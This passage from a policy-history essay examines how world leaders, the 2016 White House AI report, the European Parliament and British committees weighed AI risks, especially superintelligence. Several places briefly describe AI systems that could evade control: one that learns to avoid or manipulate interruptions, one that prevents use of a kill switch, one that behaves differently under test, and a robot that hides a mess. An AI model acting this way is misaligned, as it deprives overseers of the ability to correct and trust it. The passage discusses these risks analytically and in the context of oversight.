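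On 22 November 2017 the radio host Hugh Hewitt asked Hillary Clinton about "big tech", and she raised AI herself, according to Becker's Hospital Review. She said Gates, Musk and Hawking were "sounding an alarm that we're not hearing", which was that "artificial intelligence is not our friend". Her own examples were much more down to earth. She asked what would happen to millions of lorry drivers, parcel couriers and taxi drivers once cars drove themselves, and said the country was "totally unprepared". Business Insider's *'Artificial intelligence is not our friend'* reports that she also worried about household devices recording what people say, so that others could use it against them. Because she cited Hawking before giving these examples, a listener could easily have thought that job losses were his main concern.

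A year after losing the election, Clinton said that as president she would have set up a "blue ribbon commission", a panel of experts from many fields, to work out what American policy on AI should be. Brown, in *Hillary Clinton Reveals How She Would Have Tackled the A.I. Era*, gives the Warren Commission on the Kennedy assassination and the 2006 Iraq Study Group as earlier examples. This would have been a small commitment at best, since a commission costs little and governments sometimes appoint one to put off a decision.

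### May, Macron and Merkel

Theresa May, the British prime minister, spoke to political and business leaders at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 25 January 2018. Britain was leaving the European Union and wanted investment, and she presented it as the place to build AI companies, citing DeepMind as proof. The full text is in the UK government's *PM's speech at Davos 2018* (2018).

May named three risks that bear on AI. She said many people feared that they and their children would lose out on the jobs of the future, and that people with "malevolent intentions" would exploit new technologies. She also said algorithms might perpetuate the biases of their developers. She answered the fear about jobs with a national retraining scheme and the concern about bias with a new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which would work with other countries on the safe and ethical use of AI. She was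 vaguer about misuse, and most of what she said about it concerned terrorist and abusive material on social media. She did not mention autonomous weapons or superintelligence. Near the end, she told her audience to remember "above all" that "the risks and challenges we face do not outweigh the opportunities".

That sentence puts opportunity first, about as explicitly as a prime minister's speech ever does. The ethics centre was still a real institution with a job to do, although BBC's *UK PM seeks 'safe and ethical' artificial intelligence* pointed out that the government had already announced it in the autumn budget. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which studies threats to humanity's survival, welcomed the plan on the day of the speech. People who worried about the most extreme risks were evidently pleased to see any government body with AI safety in its remit.

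Emmanuel Macron was more willing to talk about what could go wrong. The French president launched a national AI strategy at the Collège de France in Paris on 29 March 2018, and Digital Watch's *French president launches national AI strategy* quotes him as saying that the revolution was happening now and not in 50 or 60 years. Axios' *Macron on how AI will shape the future, and threaten democracy* (2018) summarizes a Wired interview from about the same time, in which he said that AI could "totally dismantle our national cohesion and the way we live together". He gave the example of medical records, which could transform health care or be abused by private companies. He expected AI to destroy jobs in the very short run while creating others. On weapons, he was "dead against" letting AI kill, because somebody always has to bear responsibility.

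Macron said he had to be able to guarantee citizens that an algorithm did not discriminate by sex or age. He said people would eventually reject the technology if a government did not treat this as equal in importance to innovation. At least in words, he gave a risk the same weight as economic growth, and few other leaders went that far. His reason was partly tactical, since he wanted France to have the strongest AI industry in Europe and public distrust would get in the way. Campus France's *Discours d'Emmanuel Macron sur l'intelligence artificielle au sommet AI For Humanity* (2018) describes the €1.5 billion he announced as money to make France a major player in AI.

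Macron's technical judgement was uneven. He called the idea of cars operating without drivers "pure imagination", but driverless taxis have since proved him wrong. When he opened the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum in Paris that November, his remarks on AI were generic. He listed it among many changes that brought "incredible opportunities" and new challenges (Macron, 2018, *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron*).

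The German chancellor, Angela Merkel, said less about risk than either of them. In the Bundesregierung's *Podcast vom 23.06.2018* (2018), the German government's weekly broadcast, the first question was whether Germany was already too late, given that the big digital companies came from the United States and China. Merkel said the country would have to make an effort. Asked why it needed AI at all, she replied that people and machines should not compete, and that machines must go on serving people. She named one risk, that somebody might misuse the growing mass of personal data. On 29 May she had invited experts to a hearing, which the Bundesregierung (2018) lists among the foundations of its planned AI strategy.

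By December even Merkel's point about data was hard to find in accounts of what she said. In the German government's official account, *Digital summit in Nürnberg*, she said that AI would free people from boring tasks and give them more time for creative ones. The account mentions no risk from AI. In the Bangkok Post's *Merkel says German 'Mittelstand' mustn't fall behind in AI race*, she warned the country's small and medium-sized firms about missing out on AI.

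### Xi's instructions to the party

Xi Jinping had more power to act on AI than any of the Europeans, and he spoke to people whose job was to carry out his wishes. On 31 October 2018 he led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the group of about 25 people at the top of the Chinese Communist Party. South China Morning Post's *Develop and control* reports that it was his first Politburo study session on the subject. An expert lectures at these sessions, which the leadership also uses to build agreement and signal its priorities to lower officials. The lecturer this time was Gao Wen, a Peking University professor who sat on the committee advising on China's AI plan.

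DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018) translates a state media summary of Xi's speech. Nearly all of the summary is about growth, original research and keeping core technologies under Chinese control, but a passage near the end covers risk. In it, Xi said officials should "strengthen the analysis and prevention of potential risks", protect national security and the interests of the people, and ensure that AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable". He also called for research on legal and ethical problems and for laws and institutions to deal with them.

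Given the speech's concern with national security and technological independence, "controllable" more likely means that the state and its institutions can control how AI develops and who uses it. Nothing else in the summary suggests that Xi meant the word as Russell or Bostrom might. He did not say which risks he meant. In a letter to an AI conference in Shanghai that September, he had stressed what AI would do for the economy, public services and city management, according to a summary by the computer scientist Tan Tieniu (2018) in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*.

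Despite this vagueness, leaders at the top of the Chinese state had information about the risks of AI. Tan's summary comes from a lecture he gave that autumn to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. He described a "devil camp" that considered AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and a report on malicious uses of AI by Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and other institutions. He listed loss of privacy and loss of control over security among the possible harms, and said that general AI was still in its starting phase. The briefing was reasonable by the standards of 2018, and it covered the dangers more fully than the official account of Xi's speech did.

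The Politburo did not hold another study session on AI until April 2025, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. The gap of more than six years suggests that China's leaders saw no need to study the subject together sooner. It does not prove neglect, because China had a national plan and ministries to carry it out.

### Putin's sentence and the lines around it

Vladimir Putin made the period's most famous remark about AI to schoolchildren, during a televised "open lesson" in Yaroslavl on 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year. More than a million pupils were expected to watch. His opening remarks, in Johnson's Russia List's *[Putin at] National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), are about choosing a career and about competition, and do not mention AI. He said that some countries had far more people than Russia and better technology,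 so Russia would need great advances to keep its sovereignty.

Putin's words on AI come from press reports of the session, and usually only one sentence is quoted: "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." On its own, it sounds like a statement of intent, and Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, noted that some "more excitable outlets" had reported it as a plan for Russia to take over the world with AI.

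Just before that sentence, Putin had said that AI brought "colossal opportunities" and also threats that were difficult to predict. He went on to say that it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly, according to Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler* (2017). GantNews reported that he wanted to keep the technology out of any single "pair of hands" and promised that if Russia led in AI, it would share its technology with the world as it did with nuclear technology. In this context, the famous sentence reads at least partly as a warning about what would happen if one country got too far ahead.

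Putin's opposition to an AI monopoly may have been self-interested, since a leader who expects to come second has good reason to oppose one. Russia also sells nuclear power stations abroad, so by "sharing" AI he may have meant exporting it. In the same talk, he predicted that drones would fight future wars and that a side whose drones had been destroyed would have to surrender. He had previously called for more development of autonomous weapons, according to The War Zone's *Putin Says Whoever Has the Best Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (2017). Meyer connected the remark about monopoly to the fear, which he attributed to Bostrom and Musk, that the first superintelligence would leave all competitors behind. The two ideas are similar, but Putin didn't mention superintelligence in the reported remarks, and ordinary rivalry between states explains them well enough.

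Putin did touch on loss of control three weeks later, when he visited the Russian technology company Yandex on 21 September. According to TASS's *Yandex forecasts industrial revolution in 2020s*, he asked Yandex's chief executive, Arkady Volozh, when artificial intelligence would "consume" humankind. Big Think's *Putin Weighs in on Artificial Intelligence and Elon Musk Is Alarmed* translates the question more bluntly, as when AI would "eat us". Volozh, whose company sells AI, said he hoped it never would. It is impossible to tell whether Putin was worried or making conversation.

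Putin's address to parliament in March 2018 is a better guide to his priorities than his remarks in Yaroslavl six months earlier, because it was a prepared speech to Russia's lawmakers. The full quotation from Yaroslavl mentions unpredictable threats, but in March he wanted lawmakers to act on the danger of falling behind. As The Wilson Quarterly (2018) quotes the address, countries that failed to ride the technological wave would be "submerged and drown", and Russia needed to remove all barriers to developing and using AI as soon as possible.

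### The speakers on the four levels

The table below covers only what each leader said in these statements, and leaves out spending on AI in general.

| Speaker | Mentioning | Understanding | Ranking | Committing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | Misuse, markets, loss of control, arms race | Good; kept narrow and general AI apart and gave mechanisms | Hostile actors before machines taking over | A directive to his security team, apparently informal |
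| Mnuchin | Jobs; dismissed in March 2017, accepted later | Poor at first; set narrow AI aside when asked about jobs | Off his "radar screen" | None |
| Clinton | Existential threat, jobs, privacy | Clear on jobs, weak on existential threat | Gave way to the needs of the campaign | None possible; would have appointed a commission |
| May | Jobs, misuse, bias | Adequate on jobs and bias | Opportunities above risks | Ethics centre and retraining scheme |
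| Macron | Democracy, privacy, bias, jobs, weapons | Good on bias, poor on self-driving cars | Bias level with innovation | Opposed AI that kills, but announced no treaty position |
| Merkel | Misuse of data | Little shown | Falling behind came first | None |
| Xi | Unspecified "potential risks" | Little shown | Development came first | Told officials to prepare laws and ethical rules |
| Putin | Unpredictable threats, monopoly, AI "consuming" human intelligence | Little shown | Falling behind came first | None |

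## The White House report of October 2016 and its case for waiting

Political leaders seldom gave superintelligence more than a sentence or two. The National Science and Technology Council discussed it for about half a page in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 12 October 2016. That half-page is the fullest official reasoning on the subject from these years. The Council recommended, in effect, that the government wait, and it gave its reasons.

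### How the report came about

In May 2016 the White House set up a subcommittee on machine learning and AI. Its members came from 20 departments and agencies, including the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency, and from seven White House offices. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who was then the government's deputy chief technology officer, co-chaired it. Between late May and early July, officials held five public workshops with universities and other partners, and more than 2,000 people attended. The workshop in Pittsburgh dealt with safety and control. One speaker there was Dario Amodei, the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, who now runs the AI company Anthropic.

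In September the White House (2016) released the 161 replies to its request for public comments. By comparison, Donald Trump's second administration received more than 10,000 comments on its AI plan in 2025, according to Public Knowledge's *Hopes and Fears for President Trump’s AI Action Plan*.

The National Science and Technology Council made 23 recommendations, and most are about using AI well or getting more of it. The council said agencies should release data for training AI systems, hire technical experts, adapt the rules for self-driving cars and drones, and put more money into basic research. Several recommendations address present risks. For example, agencies that use AI to make decisions about individuals should check that the systems work and are fair, and the government should finish a single policy on autonomous weapons. In three others, the council asked officials or companies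 to watch for progress in AI and report it, but it did not mention superintelligence in any of the 23.

### The case for waiting

The Council's argument about superintelligence runs roughly as follows:

1. General AI is at least decades away.
2. The right policies for the near-to-medium term are almost exactly the same whether or not the fears about superintelligence are justified.
3. The best way to prepare for the speculative risks is to tackle the smaller ones that already exist, while also investing in research on the longer term.
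4. So long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little impact on current policy.

The case for waiting depends mostly on the claim that the same policies are best whether or not the fears come true. If that is right, a government doesn't need to know how likely the fears are to come true. But the claim is believable only if there is plenty of time, so the forecast of when general AI will arrive matters a great deal. A worried government with forty years to prepare would train engineers and pay for research, as an unworried one would. With five years, it would do things that an unworried government would never consider. *The Future And Artificial Intelligence*, published in HuffPost the same month, made this objection, finding no fault with the logic but questioning the assumption that the long-term concerns really were long-term.

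The conclusion that fears of superintelligence should have little impact on policy is also stronger than it needed to be. The Council added that superintelligence should not be "the main driver" of AI policy. Few people would have disputed that, but a subject can deserve a good deal of attention without being the main driver. GeekWire reported the Council's recommendation as a prediction, writing that the fears were "likely to have" little impact.

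### How far off was general AI?

John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, wrote in their covering letter that machines were "very unlikely" to match human intelligence across the board within 20 years. The Council said this was "at least decades" away and attributed that estimate to a consensus of private-sector experts. But a footnote to that sentence said expert opinion ranged from 2030, only 14 years away, to centuries from now. Experts who disagreed that widely had not reached much of a consensus.

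Sixteen pages later the Council cited a survey in which half of the respondents thought human-level AI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. This was the one that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. They had run it in 2012 and 2013, well before AlphaGo, and 170 of the 549 people they invited replied:

| Group | Replies | Even chance by (median) | Average chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
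|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences on general AI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

The Council called these people "AI researchers", but many in the philosophy group did no technical work, and the largest group consisted of people who had chosen to attend conferences on general AI. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences from which the first two groups came. Their definition was also fairly undemanding, since a machine only had to do most human professions as well as a typical person. The Council therefore had good reason to treat 2040 as too early.

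Even so, the survey doesn't support "very unlikely". The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance by 2022 and a 50 per cent chance by 2040. A straight line between those points gives about 40 per cent by 2036. The most-cited authors gave 10 per cent by 2024 and 50 per cent by 2050, and the same crude calculation gives just under 30 per cent. Few people would call a 30 per cent chance very unlikely. The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, which was not yet out, would have supported the Council's claim better, but the same method still gives more than 20 per cent.

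The Council had reasonable grounds to distrust all such forecasts. It cited a review in which technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin-flips, and another in which most of 95 predictions made since 1950 had put general AI about 20 years away. But "at least decades" is also a long-range forecast. If such forecasts are so unreliable, general AI might come early or late, and the Council concluded only that it might come late. It also quoted the survey's dates but left out the respondents' estimates of how likely an extremely bad outcome was, which were more relevant to whether the fears deserved attention.

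The forecast can't be called wrong yet, since 2036 is ten years away, but the Council's reason for it looks much weaker now. The Council saw a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI, and thought that decades of trying to cross it by expanding narrow systems had achieved little. Since then, developers have made a lot of progress toward general AI by training one kind of system with ever more data and computing power.

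### Which policies would have differed

Much of what the Council recommended would have made sense whether or not superintelligence was coming, since a government benefits from technical experts and secure computers in either case. In *Beneficial Precaution*, Rubin considers the general problem, in which some specialists predict a catastrophe and others call it science fiction. An attractive answer is to take precautions that are worthwhile even if the sceptics are right.

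But some policies do differ, and the most important is probably how fast to develop AI. The Council wanted a steady increase in public and private spending on AI research. It quoted Jason Furman, the president's chief economist, as saying that his biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough of" it. Faster progress makes people richer sooner if AI is an ordinary technology, but if a superintelligence could escape human control and nobody yet knows how to prevent that, it also leaves less time to find out. So the fears, if justified, would at least call for a different balance between making AI more capable and making it controllable.

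The Council also asked companies to keep the government informed about general progress, but it didn't suggest requiring them to. A government that considered superintelligence a serious possibility would be unlikely to rely on voluntary disclosure.

The clearest difference is in diplomacy. The Council proposed more international collaboration on AI research. A July 2026 proposal, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), calls for a deal between all the major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, so that superintelligence would arrive over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. It also calls for the two countries to be highly transparent with each other about AI research, which co-author Daniel Kokotajlo discussed on a Lawfare podcast. Its authors expect a slowdown to ease job losses as well, but it would be a very expensive way to protect jobs and makes sense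 mainly if the fears about control are justified.

Nobody was pressing the White House for anything like this in 2016. Most of those who replied to its request opposed broad regulation, and the worried experts mainly wanted research, which the Council endorsed in principle. So "almost exactly the same policies" was close to the truth in the autumn of 2016, but the Council was wrong not to give any indication of when that would change.

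The word "almost" is also a problem, because the few policies that differ may be the most important ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe costing $10 trillion has a 2 per cent chance of happening, and that a research programme would remove one-hundredth of that chance. The expected saving is 0.02 × 0.01 × $10 trillion, or $2 billion. A $50 million programme would be well worth funding, even though it would be a tiny part of AI policy and would almost certainly turn out to have been unnecessary.

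### Practising on today's risks

The Council's own examples are its best evidence for starting with present risks. A photo-captioning program had labelled some pictures of dark-skinned people "gorilla", although its developers had tested it and found it accurate on a high percentage of photos. The Council also described a hypothetical program that looks for false names. Invented names are often unique, so the program learns to flag unusual first names and then rejects real people from a small ethnic minority. This can happen even if nobody is prejudiced and the data represent the population perfectly.

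An official who understands these cases has learned that a system can cause harm nobody intended while doing what its training rewarded, and this lesson is relevant to superintelligence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives another example, a cleaning robot that covers up a mess.

Practice on present risks helps most with systems somewhat more capable than today's, and progressively less with those far beyond them, because the remedies depend on testing for foreseeable failures or learning from past ones. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Pittsburgh workshop that the best protection available was to list the possible bad outcomes and test for each. That works when engineers can think of the outcomes and the system doesn't behave differently under test. Aviation, which the Council held up as a model, became safe partly because airlines share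 data on incidents and the industry learns from each one. If people could not stop a system, the first serious incident might leave them no chance to apply what they learned.

That is presumably why the Council also wanted longer-term research. But none of its 23 recommendations was for research on controlling very capable systems. It urged the government to prioritise "basic and long-term AI research", which mostly means making AI better, and left safety engineering to AI professionals and their societies. One of the seven strategies in a companion research plan did cover safety and security.

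Others have since given different reasons for putting present harms first. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, worried that superintelligence was drawing attention away from these harms. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argues that talk of general AI gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing systems affect people's lives. Neither concern applies to the Council, which discussed bias, safety and jobs at far greater length than superintelligence.

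### Critics and defenders

The harshest early critic was Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, mocked officials for repeating a comparison between AI and mobile computing. He thought AI should be compared to the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. He wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system, and the government to look for powerful AI systems around the world as it looks for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

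Hibbard's main argument was that minds have a physical basis, so engineers will eventually build better ones. That is a good reason to think superintelligence is possible, but it gives no indication of when, and the Council's case depended on timing. His practical proposals were stronger. A right to know would help people harmed by biased software, and a search for powerful systems would have given the government the early warning it said it wanted. Hibbard also suspected that officials were knowingly understating AI's impact to avoid alarming people, but he offered no evidence.

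Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, wrote the most favourable review by a specialist. Bundy (2017), in *Review of “Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence”*, said the Council "wisely ignores" the singularity, the supposed moment when machine intelligence rapidly surpasses ours. He saw no sign that progress towards general AI would improve in the foreseeable future. He criticised the Council's handling of nearer problems. It had said nothing about the personal data that Facebook and Google collect, hadn't addressed how doctors could trust a diagnosis that no one can explain, and had put off the hard questions about jobs and weapons. Bundy thought there might be a period of mass unemployment even if the long-run effect was benign.

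Felten, who had helped to write the report, later argued in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that almost nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially, so there was little reason to expect machine intelligence to do so. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that the growth rate of the human population had risen from about 0.001 per cent a year to 1 per cent, so the population had grown faster than exponentially.

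Felten also used chess as evidence, in a passage that Boing Boing's *Critical perspectives on the Singularity from eminent computer scientist Ed Felten* (2018) reproduces. Computing power and chess algorithms had both improved exponentially for over 30 years, while the playing strength of the best programs, measured in Elo points, had risen in a straight line. On the Elo scale, a player who is 100 points ahead should win 64 per cent of the time, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again, so a lead of 400 points means 10 to 1 and a lead of 1,000 points more than 300 to 1. Straight-line progress on this scale took chess programs far beyond any human player. The chess record is decent evidence against a sudden explosion, but not evidence that machines will stop near the human level.

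According to Chou (2018), Felten predicted in a January 2018 talk a gradual transition in which people and machines work together. If he was right, governments would have more time to react, provided someone was monitoring the transition.

The most persuasive support for the report came from people who feared superintelligence. MIRI called the result "very promising" because officials had acknowledged the debate about AI risk and recommended research on longer-term problems. The best defence of the Council is therefore that it gave the worried experts much of what they had asked for. This is a good reason to support its recommendations, but it does not justify the phrases "very unlikely" or "little impact".

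### The three milestones, ten years on

Waiting is a reasonable policy only if someone can tell when to stop. The Council understood this, and so did Obama, who told Wired that there was "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks", as MIRI noted. Officials had asked researchers which advances would suggest that general AI was approaching, and they got three kinds of answer:

| Kind of milestone | The Council's example | Position at the end of 2026 |
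|---|---|---|
| Success at broader, less structured tasks | A robot that does the full range of routine housecleaning as well as a person | Reached for much computer work, but not for housework |
| One method in place of several | A single method for applications that used to need different ones | Reached |
| A solution to a specific technical challenge, most often transfer learning (using what a system learned on one task to learn another faster) | A system that learns to translate English into Spanish, then quickly picks up Chinese to French or Russian poetry | Largely reached |

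In 2016 engineers normally built one system to translate and another to label pictures. A single large neural network can now do both, as well as write software and prove theorems. Developers still add other components, such as search and proof-checking programs, but the Council's test was only whether one method could handle tasks that had needed several methods.

Such a network can also write Russian poetry, and it often learns an unfamiliar task from a few examples. Some of this is less impressive than it seems, because the training data already included plenty of Russian. Housework remains the clearest failure, since robots can do individual chores such as folding laundry, but none is known to match a person across a whole house.

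By the standards of 2016, general AI should have looked much closer for some years now. The Council recommended that the subcommittee track the milestones and report on them to senior officials, but it did not say what they should do if any were reached. It also foresaw that competition might make companies more secretive and progress harder to follow.

### The December report and the next administration

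The Council had left the economics to a follow-up, and the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) appeared on 20 December, a month before Obama left office. It put the share of jobs under threat over the next decade or two at between 9 and 47 per cent, and expected low-paid, less-educated workers to suffer most. It also noted that shrinking and closing businesses already destroy about 6 per cent of American jobs every three months, while new jobs replace them. The report expressed more concern about the people who lose those jobs, since displaced workers often still earn at least 10 per cent less a decade later.

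They recommended investing in AI, educating people for new kinds of work, and helping workers through the transition with measures such as stronger unemployment insurance. They wrote that most of this would be important regardless of AI. The Council had reasoned the same way about superintelligence, but the reasoning works better here, because a laid-off driver needs help whatever the cause. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), a summary for the public, said that AI might have no large new effects on the economy or might cause a much bigger shock, and that policymakers had to be ready for both. Officials did not plan for the same range of possibilities with general AI.

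The covering letter to the December report also calls human-level AI within 20 years "unlikely", whereas October's called it "very unlikely". Holdren and Smith signed both letters, but the unexplained change does not prove that they had changed their minds. An editor may have made it.

The Executive Office of the President described the economic effects of AI as a challenge for "the next Administration and its successors". Trump's first administration kept the companion research plan. The 2019 update retained all seven strategies, including the one on safety, and added an eighth on partnerships with industry. There was less continuity on jobs, at least at first, as Mnuchin's remark about his radar screen showed three months after the December report. Superintelligence was still missing from the main White House plan in July 2025, Trump's AI Action Plan, which Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint*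 (2025) criticised for failing to address it or general AI.

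## What national strategies, threat assessments and parliamentary reports said about risk

The White House explained why it gave superintelligence so little weight. Most other governments and parliaments gave it a sentence or nothing, and didn't explain why. Their documents therefore need closer reading, with attention to which capabilities the drafters described, which risks they named, how much space they gave each risk, and whether they recommended anything in response.

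The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* on 12 October 2016, the same day as the White House's report. The MPs wrote that general AI did not yet exist, and that people disagreed about when it might arrive and whether it was possible. They then quoted a warning by Stephen Hawking and three other scientists, including Stuart Russell, that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction was "potentially our worst mistake ever". In the next paragraph the MPs moved on to the difference between robots and AI.

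The MPs distinguished narrow AI from general AI, which suggests that they understood the technology. But they mentioned the risk in only one sentence, did not explain what the mistake might lead to, and made no recommendation about it.

How much a document shows about a government's concern also depends on who wrote it. The Commons committee consisted of MPs from outside the government, who could criticise ministers but could not commit them to anything. China's State Council was giving instructions to its own ministries. A committee has very little to lose by using strong words, so mild words from a cabinet can be better evidence that a government took the risks seriously.

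### Three versions of a European warning

*Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), a draft from the European Parliament Committee on Legal Affairs, contains one of the most alarming sentences in any official document of the period. Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg who prepared the draft in May, wrote that AI could surpass human intellect within a few decades. If people did not prepare for this, she warned, it could challenge their ability to control their own creation and perhaps even "to ensure the survival of the species".

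The European Parliament Committee on Legal Affairs' *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), dated 27 January, shortened the sentence to mention only a possibility that AI would surpass human intellect "in the long-term". The full Parliament kept the shorter wording when it adopted its resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), on 16 February. The Parliament's official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, records a vote of 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions.

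| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Committee report, January 2017 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI beyond human intellect | Possible within a few decades; could threaten human control and survival | Possible in the long term; no danger named | As in January |
| Human control | Not among the general principles | People must have control over intelligent machines "at all times" | As in January |
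| Research on risk | Programmes with short-term checks on results | Research into possible long-term risks and opportunities | As in January |
| Lost jobs | Countries should seriously consider a basic income | Examine a tax on robots' work | Analyse what automation might do to social security |

In May, Delvaux had described a danger to the human species but asked only for research with short-term checks. By January her colleagues had deleted the sentence about this danger and added a request for research into long-term risks. The new request was a small improvement, and it deserves more weight than the change in tone, which suggests that they had stopped taking loss of control seriously. But without the deleted sentence, it is unclear whether the members meant loss of control or something else, such as unemployment.

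Parliament's priority was legal liability for damage, judging by the space the resolution gives each subject. The resolution has 35 recitals, the "whereas" clauses in which Parliament gives its reasons, and 68 numbered paragraphs of opinions and requests. Ten recitals and eleven paragraphs cover liability, while only one short recital covers AI that surpasses human intellect.

Under European product law at the time, a person injured by a robot had to prove the damage, a defect in the robot and the link between the two. A robot that learns from experience might cause harm even if it had no defect when it left the factory. The European Parliament therefore asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider two approaches. Under strict liability, the victim would have to prove only the damage and that the robot caused it. Under a "risk management" approach, liability would fall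 on whoever was best placed to reduce the risk. Parliament also suggested compulsory insurance, as for cars, and raised the possibility of eventually giving the most sophisticated robots the legal status of "electronic persons", an idea that caught many people's attention.

Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself, so its resolution formally asked the Commission for legislation on questions foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years. The surveyed researchers thought general AI would probably not arrive within that period, so the only request that could have led to a law did not cover the long-term risks.

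Parliament also did little to back up its demand for human control "at all times". An annex contains a model licence, under which designers should build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)", and a voluntary code, under which engineers should make robots' actions reversible. These are sensible precautions for a factory robot or a care robot, but they do not address the possibility that a capable system might prevent people from using the switch.

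### Two British committees

The Commons committee came closer to the problem that Obama's joke about the power cord had left out. It reported that DeepMind and Oxford researchers were working on a way to interrupt a system repeatedly without the system "learning how to avoid or manipulate these interventions". The MPs treated this as part of verification, which means checking that a system does what its designers intended. Several witnesses told them that verification was especially hard for systems that keep learning after they enter service, because a system can pass its tests and then change. Michael Osborne, an Oxford researcher, said that people in the field had put performance ahead of understanding their algorithms.

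The committee had taken up AI because it had asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy and the government could not produce one. In its first written evidence to the inquiry, the government listed other bodies that were discussing the technology's broader impact but did not mention any role for itself. When the MPs asked about this, it answered that it had "a role to play in managing and mitigating any risks".

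People who worried about human extinction had good access to this inquiry. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), from a hearing on 24 May, lists a joint submission by the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute. The four groups suggested a commission like Mary Warnock's, which examined the ethics of IVF in the 1980s. The innovation foundation Nesta suggested something similar, and the MPs' main proposal on ethics and law was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

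The MPs wanted this commission to advise on "any regulation required on limits to its progression". Read literally, this would allow the commission to consider restricting how far AI advanced, but the MPs did not elaborate. They thought it too soon for rules covering the whole sector, and the issues they listed for monitoring were verification, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety. The worried researchers seem to have influenced the kind of body the MPs proposed more than the issues the MPs wanted it to study.

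The committee gave weapons three paragraphs and made no recommendation about them. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns against weapons causing unacceptable harm, told the MPs that a person should always specify the target. They also reported the government's position that existing humanitarian law was enough and that British weapons would always remain under human control. They noted Article 36's complaint that officials had not explained what that control would involve, but did not take a side.

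In the committee's press notice, WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016), the interim chair, Tania Mathias, said that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled Star Wars. The government replied on 16 January 2017, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2017). The next day, the Royal Society (2017) welcomed the government's "signal" that it would draw on expertise to find the best principles and regulation, though this was not yet a decision.

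The House of Lords set up a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in June 2017 to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. The committee received 223 written submissions and questioned 57 witnesses, and a data-science company taught its members to program a neural network. The committee concluded in *AI in the UK*, published in April 2018, that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". Its members had discussed superintelligent machines but believed that the real risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature".

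This is an explicit ranking, which the MPs did not offer, but the peers gave little evidence for it. They wrote that there had been "little to no progress" towards general AI, and cited one witness, the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. They also reported a complaint that talk of superintelligence distracted people from more immediate problems. One of the two witnesses cited for that was Toby Walsh, who had organised the letter on autonomous weapons eight months before the report. His evidence shows that an expert could worry a great deal about one risk from AI while calling another remote.

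Other witnesses had more of an interest in calming public fears. Many AI researchers told the peers that films and newspapers had given the public too negative a view of AI, and some feared a backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. They may well have been right about the newspapers, but a committee that hears mostly from people who build a technology should expect them to say that fears of it are exaggerated.

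The peers were better informed and more specific about present dangers. Their report opens with an imagined day on which an MP denies being the person in a damaging video and a fraudulent email copies a partner's writing style. For the email, they cited the report on malicious uses of AI from two months earlier. Their chapter on reducing risks, about a tenth of the main text, covers legal liability, crime and autonomous weapons. They asked the Law Commission, which reviews English law, to clarify who is liable when AI does harm. They also criticised the Ministry of Defence for defining an autonomous weapon as one that could understand a commander's higher-level intent. Hardly any foreseeable weapon would meet that definition, so a government that promised never to build autonomous weapons would be giving up almost nothing.

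### What China's State Council meant by risk

China's plan of July 2017 is mostly about research and industry, but the State Council put its first warning in the opening section, where it said it expected AI to disrupt employment, law, privacy and international relations. It told officials to "minimize risk, and ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI" (DigiChina's translation). Xi Jinping used almost the same words to the Politburo fifteen months later.

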